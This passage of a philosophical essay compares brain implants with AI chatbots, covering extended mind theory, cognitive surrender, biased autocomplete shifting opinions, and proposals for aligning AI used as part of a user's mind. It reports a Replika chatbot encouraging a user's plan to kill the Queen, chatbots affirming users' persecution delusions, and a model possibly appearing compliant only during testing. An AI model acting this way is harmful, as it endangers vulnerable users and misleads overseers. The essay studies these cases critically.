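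Many AI systems also pursue goals over many steps. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that a system's lack of autonomy is crucial to seeing it as an extension rather than a collaborator. In 2019, they could reasonably treat autonomous systems and thinking aids as separate products, but now the same model can be either one, depending on how people use it. Imperial College London's *The Humanity Stat* describes a study of 244 management consultants and about 5,000 of their exchanges with AI. About 60% of the consultants worked with AI in a continuous back-and-forth, testing and extending what it produced, and 14% used it only for selected tasks. The other 27% relied on it most, handing over whole workflows, and developed neither AI skills nor skills in their own field. Only the first group came close to using AI as an extension of their own thinking.

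AI systems also serve other people's goals. Ganapini and colleagues argue that companies design many of them to keep users engaged, and that users cannot inspect those aims. They call it "cognitive colonization" when a person habitually relies on a system and takes its conclusions as her own, while outsiders set its direction, hide that direction from her, and steer her in ways she would reject if she thought about it. They describe this as a theoretical construct that nobody has yet isolated in an experiment. It also depends heavily on the claim that people feel the AI is part of their own thinking, because a person who still regards it as separate from herself can distrust it as she would a salesman.

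An AI's hidden workings are a weaker reason to call it a partner than they first seem, because Inga can't see how her memory works either. The important difference is control, since a company can own and adjust the AI's hidden workings but not Inga's memory.

An AI might be both a partner and an extension of its user's thinking. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes long-married couples who remember an event by talking about it, each adding details until they have a memory that neither could have produced alone. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category for creative work with AI that lies between what a person intends from within and what an outside process contributes. This category seems to fit the implant user Mark, who picks his replies from a list ChatGPT gives him.

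Some users have described their bond with an AI system. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, the decision affected an estimated 800,000 people and drew a public backlash. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) write that by their own accounts these users knew what they were talking to, and objected because something in the interaction mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann complain that institutions treated those accounts as symptoms of dependency instead of as testimony. The complaint is fair, and one could make it on behalf of many implant patients. But the users' testimony is mostly about a relationship, which is usually with someone else, whereas Leggett said that her device had become her.

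### Otto's conditions

The original conditions for an extended mind give a more definite test. Suppose one person uses a chatbot and another uses a writing assistant that suggests endings for sentences in emails and documents.

Otto relied on his notebook constantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. That is much less often than Otto used his notebook, though the heaviest chatbot users may come close. The writing assistant is available only while its user is writing, which for a lawyer could be most of the working day. Chatbots and the writing assistant are both easy to reach, and the writing assistant is even easier to reach than the notebook because its suggestions appear before anyone asks.

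Otto also trusted his notebook automatically. Margondai and colleagues argue that a chatbot doesn't meet this condition if its user is sensible, because a sensible user checks what it says and so treats it as a source to consult rather than part of their thinking. Many people don't check, though. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three preregistered experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people answered questions designed to test whether they would stop and think. They could consult an AI, which the researchers set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Most people who consulted it accepted its answer even when it was wrong, and Ganapini and colleagues report that this persisted under time pressure and when the researchers changed the incentives. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender.

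So the thesis has the odd consequence that a chatbot becomes part of a careless person's mind sooner than a careful person's. Clark could accept this, because people also trust bad memories. But Ganapini and colleagues point out that nobody surrenders to their own mind, and that people would probably accept wrong answers from a confident human adviser too. If so, we can't tell from automatic trust whether the AI has become part of someone's thinking or they are just obeying it.

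Trust works differently with the writing assistant, because it mostly offers wording and the user sees each suggestion before accepting it. But this check is quick, and the user is probably judging whether the phrase sounds right, not whether they would have thought of it.

A chatbot's new answer fails the remaining condition, past endorsement, and so does the writing assistant's next suggestion. But if someone tells a chatbot that their daughter is allergic to nuts, and it stores the fact and brings it up when they plan a party, the stored fact is very like an entry in the notebook. Similarly, once the user has accepted a suggested sentence, the document that contains it works rather like a notebook. Neither system passes as a whole unless we drop past endorsement, as Clark later did. A chatbot would then pass for someone who uses it heavily and trusts it.

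### Whose sentence was that?

An AI could pass Otto's test whether or not its user experiences it as part of their own thinking. People who get a whole text from AI often don't feel that the text is theirs. Margondai and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kosmyna and others (2025), in which 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or without help. Those who used the chatbot reported the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues call these results suggestive at most, because the study was small and a published comment has documented problems with its analysis.

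Draxler and others (2024) found something similar, which they call the AI ghostwriter effect. People did not feel they owned text that AI had written for them, but they still declared themselves its authors. Ganapini and colleagues count this as one sign that AI has become part of its user. It looks more like evidence against that, because these people took credit for work that did not feel like their own.

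A week after working with a chatbot, people may no longer be sure which ideas and sentences were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people each thought up five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped them with half of the ideas and, separately, with half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw 40 of these items mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether each idea and each sentence had come from them alone or from working with AI.

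People did worst when only the idea or only the sentence had come from AI. When the idea came from AI and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. When the person had the idea and AI wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. People did better when AI had helped with both, though still worse than with work that was entirely their own. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

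A 95% drop in the odds of being right is a large effect, but it doesn't mean that people were wrong 95% of the time. Suppose they correctly identified 95% of the ideas from their unaided work, which is odds of 19 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves about 1 to 1, so they would be right about half the time.

These figures don't show whether people mistook AI's ideas for their own or their own ideas for AI's. Zindulka and colleagues cite older research in which people confused their own solutions to word puzzles with sentences that an experimenter had given them, so the confusion may come from working closely with any source, including another person. This confusion is better evidence that people lose track of which ideas were theirs than that they ever experienced AI as part of their own thinking.

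### Opinions that arrive with the wording

AI suggestions can also change what someone thinks about a subject. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI offered completions that the researchers had deliberately biased. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the version published in March 2026. Participants' writing moved towards the AI's position, as did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Most were unaware of the AI's influence.

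The experiments don't show how the suggestions do this, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. An inline suggestion draws the writer's attention while they are deciding what to say, and their next ideas tend to stay close to it. The writer then adapts the suggestion, adding their own tone and experiences, so the AI's framing of the issue ends up in an argument that sounds like theirs. The researchers say their work is not strictly causal, and their strongest conclusions concern assistants that push an opinion.

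If this is right, the effort people put into making the text their own also helps make its opinion their own. Casey Harrell can check his decoder's output against what he meant to say, but these people may have no earlier intention to check the opinion against.

The finding is evidence that AI influences people's thinking. A persuasive article can also change readers' minds without their noticing exactly when, but nobody thinks the article has become part of their minds. Ganapini and colleagues point to experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025), in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did. They argue that an effect this large suggests that AI becomes part of users' thinking, but it could equally suggest that AI is very persuasive.

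An AI can influence people's ideas even when they keep some distance from it. Zindulka and colleagues describe a study by Guo and others in which people brainstormed with a chatbot that took a side on the topic. The participants' ideas reflected the chatbot's values, although using it made them feel less ownership of the results.

### Handing over judgement

The evidence on dependence is mixed, and much of it is about skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. It contrasts generative AI with calculators and search engines, which leave the reasoning to the student. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts AI as an extension of the mind for a one-off job such as fixing a bug, but not for someone trying to build lasting knowledge.

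Margondai and colleagues describe the most discussed case from working life, in which 19 experienced doctors began to use AI in colonoscopies. Afterward, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found a type of growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues contrast such findings with an analysis of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is only moderately reassuring, because cognitive decline may lead people to stop using technology, and most of the technology studied was not generative AI.

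Losing a skill is also different from losing control of one's life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, don't count it as a loss of power when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They say that an AI disempowers people when it gives them false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their own values. People can defer to a doctor or an AI without any of this happening.

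They looked for these risks in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. One AI model discarded the irrelevant ones, and a stronger model rated the risks in the rest from none to severe. In a severe case of handing over moral judgement, for example, a user systematically relies on the AI for answers about right and wrong.

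Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements, or decisions or actions, occurred in between 0.01% and 0.1%. But the rate varied greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

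The severe figures are easier to trust than the 8%, which depends on the boundary between mild and moderate. When Sharma and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level, but on a four-level scale the AI could still be confusing mild with moderate. The conversations all come from one company's product, two of the four researchers work for that company, and the models that did the rating were versions of Claude. The same analysis of ChatGPT conversations might give different rates.

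Some of the conversations come close to the three claims at issue. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including the wording, emojis and time to send them, and came back for the next one as soon as they had a reply. They appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. These users relied heavily on the AI, and a recipient might take the messages for the user's own voice. But some people who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had handed over the writing without absorbing the result as their own. Their complaint resembles that of the DBS patient who felt that someone else's desire had appeared in her, except that they could reread the message and see where it came from.

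Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and had taken on false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. They found no case in which a person had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but such cases would be hard to find, because a person who had fully adopted the judgement would defend it.

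Users also gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. They may like deferring, or they may have rated the advice before it went wrong. In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

### Believing something together

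In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail took a loaded crossbow to Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed his plans for weeks with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He told Sarai that he was a trained assassin from the Sith, the villains of Star Wars, and wanted revenge for historical British atrocities. Sarai told him that he was "well trained" and that his plan could work.

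Osler argues that a delusion like this can be distributed between a person and a chatbot. The argument starts from the view that people routinely think by means of the things and people around them. They do this more when they can easily reach the other party, when they trust it and when it adapts to them, and a personal chatbot can rate highly on all three. If remembering and reasoning can spread across a person and a chatbot, they can also go wrong across both. The false belief then belongs to the joint process, so it would be misleading to say that the chatbot simply passed it on.

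This can happen in two ways. The chatbot may introduce an error, for example when someone uses it to recall their past and it invents a detail that they build into their life story. Or the person may already hold a false belief, which the chatbot affirms and helps develop, as Sarai did.

Sharma's findings suggest that the second way is more common. False beliefs grew mostly because the AI agreed with users, and less often because it made things up. In one group of conversations, users kept returning with new evidence that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and the AI confirmed this over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The beliefs usually became more elaborate as the conversation went on, which fits Osler's picture of two parties building something together.

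It also fits a plainer description: Chail had a delusion and a chatbot encouraged it. Osler could reply that this leaves out how much of the belief took shape in the conversation. But people have always developed strange beliefs with the help of friends, and we usually say that the friends influenced them or shared the belief, not that one mind extended into another. We can't tell from the transcripts which description is right. Osler also treats distribution as a matter of degree, so the argument may not require a sharp answer.

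Osler's most useful observation, which doesn't depend on this, is that a chatbot serves both as a thinking aid and as something like another person. Otto's notebook can contain a false address, but it can't tell him that he is right. Sarai could agree with Chail, and its agreement presumably encouraged him because it seemed to come from someone else. If Sarai had felt to him like his own thinking, its agreement would have been little more than his own thought repeated.

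## How far does the comparison between implants and AI hold?

Differences between implants and AI make it risky to predict the effects of AI from those of implants. For example, Rita Leggett had to have brain surgery to get her implant, while Jaswant Singh Chail needed only an app to talk to the chatbot Sarai. Implants also differ from one another. An advisory implant, which only gives its user information, is more like a chatbot than a stimulator is.

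| | Stimulator | Advisory implant | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it influences the user | Current in brain tissue | Warnings | Words, suggestions and the choice of what to show |
| Consent and screening | Consent to surgery, medical selection | Consent to surgery and to a trial | Terms of service, usually no screening |
| Who follows the user | A clinician, often for years | The trial team, until the trial ends | Usually nobody |
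| Who can change it | The clinician, and the patient within limits | Mostly the trial team | The company, and the user within limits |
| How quickly change comes | Sometimes within minutes | Gradually, in Leggett's case | Usually gradually |
| What switching off does | Ends many effects, perhaps not all | Ends the warnings, but not what the user learned | Ends the help, but not the beliefs |
| What the provider gains | Sales of devices | Research data and a possible product | Subscriptions, data or attention |
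| The user's health at the start | Ill, usually after drugs failed | Ill, after drugs failed | Often healthy |

### Consent and care

People considering brain surgery have good reasons to hesitate. In *Capturing Initial Understanding and Impressions of Surgical Therapy for Parkinson's Disease*, almost half of the patients feared being awake during the operation, and more than twice as many patients would have joined a trial of a new drug as a trial of a new operation. Few people hesitate like this before using a chatbot. Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90% of internet users agreed to terms of service they had not read.

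That is fairly reasonable, since trying a chatbot once risks little and anyone can stop. Consent to surgery can also leave out what matters most, as it did for the gambler, whom nobody had warned. With AI, though, the first use is seldom the important one. A woman may start by asking a chatbot for recipes and two years later ask it whether to leave her husband, without anyone having asked her to agree to the change. She may not even have raised the subject herself. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) argues that generative AI increasingly anticipates what people are about to do and so intercepts their initiatives, including in how they relate to themselves.

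A DBS patient has a clinician who can compare them with how they were before treatment and try another setting. Nobody has that job for the woman with the recipes. Her friends might notice that she had changed, but they would have to know about the conversations to guess why. The company has the conversations but doesn't know what she was like before them.

Erler and Müller warn that a firm could program an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that suit the firm or its business partners. Implant makers have commercial interests too, as NeuroVista's patients learned when the company ran out of money. But the maker of a stimulator earns nothing extra if a patient changes his opinions or spends hours thinking about the device.

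### Causes and reasons

The most common argument for treating brain stimulation as a special threat is that it acts on people without giving them reasons. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* with three ways somebody might come to believe that the Earth is flat. They could hear someone argue for it, they could receive the same words through stimulation of the part of the brain that processes sound, or stimulation could produce the belief without their considering the idea at all. Only the last case removes the person's chance to check the idea against their other beliefs. Bypassing a person's judgement therefore matters much more than bypassing their ears. Zohny and colleagues don't think any present device can insert a single belief. Their third case is an extreme, and DBS that changes a mood or a trait bypasses judgement to a lesser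 degree.

A chatbot's answer is much more like the spoken argument. If it tells a man that his employer is cheating him, he can ask for evidence, talk to a colleague or decide that this is nonsense. Adrian could not question his stimulator in this way, and found himself chatting to strangers in shops. In a similar example from Zohny and colleagues, a shy person who starts talking to strangers during a long and difficult journey can notice the habit forming and decide whether it suits them. If stimulation made the same person outgoing, they could not do this, and might feel alienated from the result. By this argument, AI threatens the self less than stimulation does.

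The contrast is less sharp in practice. Adrian did judge his new openness and approved of it, though only after he had it. Zohny and colleagues accept that patients who know DBS has changed them may be able to evaluate the change and moderate it over time. A chance to assess an AI's reasons protects only the people who take it, and most of Shaw and Nave's participants did not when the AI was wrong.

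AI also influences people without giving them arguments. Someone can assess the articles that a recommender system shows them, but not those it leaves out. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* finds that such filtering can either help people control their own decisions or act as a kind of remote control over them. People may not feel which of these is happening. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* describes an "autonomy paradox", in which a constant supply of personalised options makes us feel freer while the system shapes the setting in which we choose.

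Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer instead distinguish between active and passive interventions. They call cognitive behavioural therapy active because it works only if the patient makes an effort over time, and DBS passive because the patient has to do very little, according to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer*. They think passive methods are more likely to change someone's identity radically or without their noticing. Elizabeth Shaw replied that what matters is whether people get a chance to reflect, and Simon Gaus pointed out that people often don't notice how moral education or yoga is changing them. Chatbots strengthen Gaus's objection. Chail put plenty of effort into discussing his plans with Sarai for weeks, but that didn't protect him.

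In *Reply to Christoph Bublitz* (2015), Focquaert and Schermer agree that every intervention, including talk therapy, first acts as a physical process in the brain. So the relevant difference can't be just whether an intervention uses electricity or words. If the test is whether the person gets to weigh the influence, Leggett's implant is more like talk therapy, since its red light gave her a reason to take a drug and left the decision to her. Her bond with it shows that a device can become part of how someone sees themselves without bypassing their judgement, which makes her case a better precedent for AI than Adrian's.

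### What stays after switching off

A great advantage of a stimulator is that somebody can turn it off. A week after the current stopped, the gambler could ignore the slot machine. Suppose a chatbot had instead persuaded him, over several months, that he had always been too timid with money and that a bolder man would take his chances. He could delete the app and still believe it, and his wife could not ask anyone to change a setting to undo the belief. He could also give reasons for it, some of them true, such as that his family used to call him stingy. He would feel that he had thought it through, and he would be partly right.

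By this argument, AI threatens the self more than stimulation does. In a small example, Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the same mistakes as a biased AI after it had stopped helping them.

An influence isn't bad just because it lasts, though. What people learn from a good teacher also stays with them and feels earned. The problem is how to tell good influences from bad ones afterwards. The gambler can check a factual belief by looking up the odds on a slot machine, but he can't check a mood that way. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, points out that brain stimulation has no content to evaluate. So switching off is a good test for moods and urges, and evidence is a good test for factual beliefs.

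Neither test works well for values. If a chatbot has convinced a man that thrift is a kind of cowardice, deleting the app won't change his mind, and he can't look up whether the belief is true. He can still discuss it with people who disagree, but he will now find them timid. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of this, though it would be hard to detect.

It would also escape Zohny and colleagues' definition, by which something threatens mental integrity when it bypasses a person's reasoning and reliably leaves them alienated from their own mental states. The persuaded gambler doesn't feel alienated. Zohny and colleagues could say that he has lost some autonomy, which they treat as a separate matter, and that seems right. But alienation, though unpleasant, is useful. The woman whose sexual desire felt foreign could complain about it and get other settings, whereas people who feel that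 a change is their own have no reason to complain.

The speed of a change matters for the same reason. An abrupt change frightens families, but it also prompts them to look for a cause, which a slow drift in someone's opinions doesn't do.

Switching off is an imperfect test for stimulation too. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, responds to critics who argue that DBS is irreversible because some of its effects may not depend on the current. Among these critics, Devan Stahl and colleagues want psychiatric DBS to face the same legal safeguards as other psychosurgery. Evidence from animals is mixed. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* examined animals from obesity research one month after stimulation. Those with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, the target in de Haan's patients, showed similar changes in brain metabolism whether or not they had received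 any current, so the electrodes themselves probably caused the changes. Animals stimulated in the lateral hypothalamus, which is involved in feeling full, had lower levels of molecules that help the brain adapt. The researchers concluded that reversibility depends on the target.

*Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* presents the removal and replacement of a patient's device as evidence that DBS is reversible. But the patient had not responded to the first device, so there was little effect to reverse.

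### Inside and outside the skull

In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that interfering with the brain is not especially problematic just because it happens inside the head. Heinrichs quotes the two versions of the parity principle that Levy built on this idea. According to the strong version, because the mind extends into the world, changing the external things people think with is ethically on a par with changing their brains, other things being equal. Under the weak version, which does not assume that the mind extends into the world, the two are on a par exactly to the extent that our reasons for objecting to a change in the brain also apply to a change in the person's surroundings.

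Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, and so produce states that the person controls less and that reflect less of who they are. Levy replies that interventions people process psychologically can be just as destructive, and that direct ones can be harmless. He adds that indirect influences currently threaten our autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones. This is plausible, if only because few people have electrodes in their brains and almost everyone hears advertisements. But it concerns how often harm happens, so someone could accept it and still think stimulation is worse in each case.

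Heinrichs argues that the strong version relies on a hidden and implausible premise, that everything which contributes to the working of a mind has the same moral value. A baseball player running to catch a ball keeps adjusting his path to the ball's flight, so the ball contributes to his thinking. Yet knocking the ball off course would break the rules of a game, while interfering with the player's visual cortex would probably be criminal assault. Heinrichs argues that even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it matters because Otto does, and Otto would matter without it.

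Heinrichs suggests asking instead whether anything could replace the outside thing, since losing something irreplaceable often means losing an ability. Leggett couldn't buy another seizure forecaster. Most people who lost a chatbot could use another company's the next day, although some GPT-4o users would say they couldn't replace theirs. By this standard, taking away an implant is usually worse than taking away an AI system. The standard is of little help in judging how either one affects people while they have it.

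Fuentes and Wajnerman Paz, in *The role of agency in the hybrid identity of neurotechnological patients*, think the parity debate has focused too much on harm to the device and too little on who is acting. They argue that if a device coerced its user's decisions, it would replace the person's agency, and we should call that person annulled rather than extended. The same could happen with AI. A man who lets a chatbot make all his decisions may be very closely integrated with it, but that would be no reason to protect the arrangement.

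The paper also describes a problem with applying the extended mind thesis to both technologies. One well-known list of criteria includes how much information passes between the person and the device, and how easily the person understands it. Smartphones meet these criteria well and deep brain stimulators meet them badly, because a stimulator gives its user no information to understand. So a chatbot could count as part of someone's mind even if the electrodes inside their head did not.

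If an AI system did count as part of its user's mind, the contrast between causes and reasons would partly reverse. The argument of *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* implies that altering the system could then count as altering the user's mind. Suppose a company retrains a chatbot, and its advice becomes more cautious. The user can still assess the reasons in each answer, but nobody gave her a reason for the change. On this view, the company has done something like adjusting a patient's stimulator while she slept.

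Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, finds the prospect less alarming, arguing that mental integrity mostly concerns conscious processes, whereas the usual account of the extended mind covers only unconscious ones, such as stored beliefs. This is only partly reassuring, because people reason consciously from what they have stored. If somebody changed the address in Otto's notebook, he would reason correctly from it and still go to the wrong street.

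None of these criticisms refutes the weak version, because it doesn't depend on where the mind ends. It only requires checking whether each objection to an implant also applies to an AI system. The risk of infection doesn't, but the worry that somebody else can change the technology without telling its user applies more strongly to AI than to most implants.

### Patients and healthy users

There is good reason not to apply what patients said about their true selves to healthy people. When de Haan's patients said they had become more themselves, they mostly meant that an illness had stopped getting in the way. A healthy person who starts using a chatbot has no hidden earlier self to recover. If she says AI has made her more herself, she probably means she gets more done or likes how she now writes, and the patients' reports are not evidence about either.

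The objection is weaker against the bad experiences, which were not relief from anything. Hannah Galvin was ill, but she felt worse because of what she learned about herself from her device, and healthy people can also learn unwelcome things about themselves from a machine.

The boundary between patients and everyone else is not very clear either. Erler and Müller describe "therapeutic enhancements", which treat a condition by giving someone an ability that healthy people lack. A paralysed man who moves a cursor by thought has such an ability. And some AI users are unwell, as Chail was when he planned an assassination with Sarai.

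Research on implants for healthy people is mostly about the future. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) conclude that such implants would raise fundamental questions about who we are and ought to be. If so, questions about the self don't depend on illness, but they were writing about possibilities and had no users to interview. Jagodic and Aničić Čandrlić reviewed 15 publications on BCI ethics and found that the concerns change with the use. The main concerns in treatment are vulnerability, consent, agency and continued care, while in enhancement they are fairness, social pressure and authenticity. This suggests that questions of authenticity get harder when the user isn't ill.

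Philosophers have debated whether machine-augmented intelligence is authentic. One argument involves an implant that does mathematics its user's brain can't manage. On this argument, the user who trusts the results is like someone with a cochlear implant who hears a siren and believes there is one, so the mathematical knowledge is authentic. This seems right about mathematics, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who finds it, but whether to forgive a brother is a different sort of question. Erler and Müller say that someone who always deferred to an AI on serious moral choices, and could only repeat its explanations, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves. They don't object to someone who lets an AI invest his savings because he would rather spend his time on other things. For moral advice, they prefer an adviser that asks questions that make the user think.

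According to the Brains Blog, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that disruption of a person's moral capacities was the strongest single predictor of whether others thought that person's identity had changed. This supports treating morality separately. They studied moral decline, not AI, but their finding suggests that if a healthy person's use of AI ever led their family to say they were no longer the same person, the likely reason would be a change in how they treated others.

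### What carries over

The patients' feelings are the weakest part of the comparison, because their sense of having recovered themselves depended too much on having been ill to apply to healthy users of AI. Their experience still gives healthy users a reason to doubt that a change is good just because it feels like their own. Janet disliked some changes that she claimed as her own, and a manic patient can feel very much like himself.

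What patients learned about dependence applies to some AI users. If a chatbot company fails, most users will lose some convenience, and those who have let a skill decline may struggle for a while. But someone like Casey Harrell would lose most of his ability to converse if he lost the AI in his decoder. He is in much the same position as Leggett, and the arguments for maintaining her device apply to his.

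The lessons about governance apply best to AI, because they don't depend on illness or on where the mind ends. Lavazza (2018) proposes in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* that neural devices should be able to detect, signal and stop any unauthorised change to the user's brain activity. The equivalent for AI would be to tell users when somebody has changed how a system advises them. This would be hard to apply, because the company usually makes the change itself and regards it as authorised. Erler and Müller suggest certifying AI advisers as we certify human ones, and say that Norway's financial sector has begun to do this.

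The clinician is harder to replace, because a neurologist can see each DBS patient regularly but nobody could do that for everyone who uses a chatbot. Users could borrow Meier and D'Sa's idea of asking Ruth about her operation with the stimulator on and again with it off. Someone who has reached a big decision with an AI could stop using it for a month, talk to people who know them, and decide again. The second answer would be weaker evidence than Ruth's, because a month without the AI doesn't undo what it has already persuaded them of.

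## What would it mean to align an AI that works as part of its user's mind?

A user can check an AI's influence on her own by going a month without it, but if she treats its conclusions as hers, she may never think to do so. She may also have no complaints, because the system follows her instructions and any wishes it helped to shape still feel like her own. Aligning such a system therefore means deciding what to check besides whether it follows instructions, and who should check it.

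Some writers want the person and the AI to keep each other in check. Others want the law to give the AI duties to its user like those a doctor has to a patient, or want outsiders to keep examining the AI as a separate agent, however close it feels to the user.

### Regulating each other

Gutoreva and colleagues object that most work on AI safety treats the AI as separate from its user, with goals that people must specify, limit or override. This made sense when a person could look at what the AI had done and judge it. But AI now often chooses what people see and shapes how their options look before they start to deliberate. It also carries out long tasks without them. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that a tool like this can change the habits of thought its user would need to supervise it. If so, misalignment is a property of the person and the AI together, and constraining the AI alone won't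 prevent it.

They propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI do different work and limit each other. The person sets the goals, judges values and interprets the situation. The AI finds patterns, combines information quickly and works out what would happen under different conditions. To keep the person exercising judgement, designers would make the AI explain its reasoning, state its uncertainty, show its sources and prompt the user to verify its information when the stakes are high.

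These are sensible suggestions, but it is unclear what would correct a user and an AI that go wrong together. Jaswant Singh Chail and his chatbot adjusted to each other for weeks. Its replies followed his plans and presumably made him surer of them. A simpler version of this happened to the Parkinson's patient in Berlin whose stimulator treated walking as a symptom. Nothing inside that loop would have stopped the error, but clinicians did because they could watch the signal on a screen while the patient walked.

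Gutoreva and colleagues could reply that Chail's case is what they call unstructured delegation, and that they address their design principles to engineers and governing bodies. But then somebody outside the pair has to decide what a good structure is and notice when a pair lacks it. This is a form of outside constraint, so their proposal seems to need what it sets out to replace.

They also suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much you can learn about one party's decisions from the other's. Suppose a woman and her AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, each say yes to half of them, and always agree. The mutual information is one bit per question, the maximum. It is one bit whether she copies the AI, the AI flatters her by repeating what she already thinks, or both simply know the answers. It would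 also be one bit if they disagreed every time. So the measure can show that two parties are closely linked, but not who is leading or whether either is right. Their other suggestion is to measure how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This is more promising, provided that researchers also find out what people conclude without seeing the suggestions.

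Critics might also say that real coordination requires partners who share goals and adapt at similar speeds, as two people do. Gutoreva and colleagues answer that people coordinate well with unequal partners all the time. A parent and a small child do, for example, but we don't leave that relationship entirely to the two of them. The inequality between a user and an AI is also of a different kind, because a company can change the AI overnight and nobody can change the user that fast. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that its assumption of continuous influence in both directions may hold only for some people and some uses.

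### A duty of loyalty

The law requires fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, to act for another person's benefit because they have power that the other person can't easily monitor. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that AI that interprets brain signals has even more of this power, since users can't see how it has read their brains, and it may act within milliseconds. They would therefore build three duties into such systems. Loyalty means never putting profit or a third party above the user, and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means competent design, testing and monitoring, and helping the user make informed decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with consent.

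In their example, a paralysed person uses a BCI to reach for things with a robotic arm. The electrodes may pick up preparatory activity before she is aware of having decided to reach, and a system designed only for speed might move the arm then. In their design, a second AI called a guardian model checks every action the main model proposes. It would let the system use the early signal to prepare, so that the arm responds better, but would not let it move the arm until she consciously intends to reach.

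The weak point is enforcement, because the company that sells the device would usually build the guardian too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that developers set the limits of any technical safeguard and can change them under financial pressure, and that a model may learn to look compliant during testing. So they add independent review boards, continuous monitoring, laws with remedies for users, and corporate forms that let directors weigh users' interests against profit. Most of this is still a proposal. Their draft law would also cover only businesses that collect or process neural data. It would not protect the woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, because the secrets she types are not neural data. To protect her, a legislature would have to go further, perhaps along the lines of the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal that firms holding sensitive data owe duties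 like a doctor's.

They cite Rita Leggett's case to argue that rules about data come far too late once a device has become part of someone's sense of self. (They also say that she sued over the loss, which the fuller accounts of her case don't support.) But a duty of loyalty would not have kept her implant working either, because NeuroVista had run out of money.

A loyal system also needs a way to decide which of its user's interests to serve when they change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues discuss a user who wants to share brain data with somebody the AI considers untrustworthy. They would have the AI warn her and suggest a less risky option. If she seemed confused or under pressure, it would pause and explain, and once she understood, it would do as she asked. This is a decent way to treat someone whose judgement the device hasn't altered, but it wouldn't protect the woman with OCD who asks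 for more current because she has never felt so good. She isn't confused or under pressure, and she understands the request. The system would raise the current and then ask whether she was content, when the increase itself would have made her happier.

Doctors face the same difficulty, and we still think they have a duty of loyalty to their patients. That duty doesn't determine which version of the patient a doctor should believe, but it does rule out some reasons for choosing, such as the doctor's own income. This matters a lot for AI, because people have good reason to worry that a company will steer its users for money. Loyalty settles conflicts between the user and the company, but not between what the user wants now and what they will want next year.

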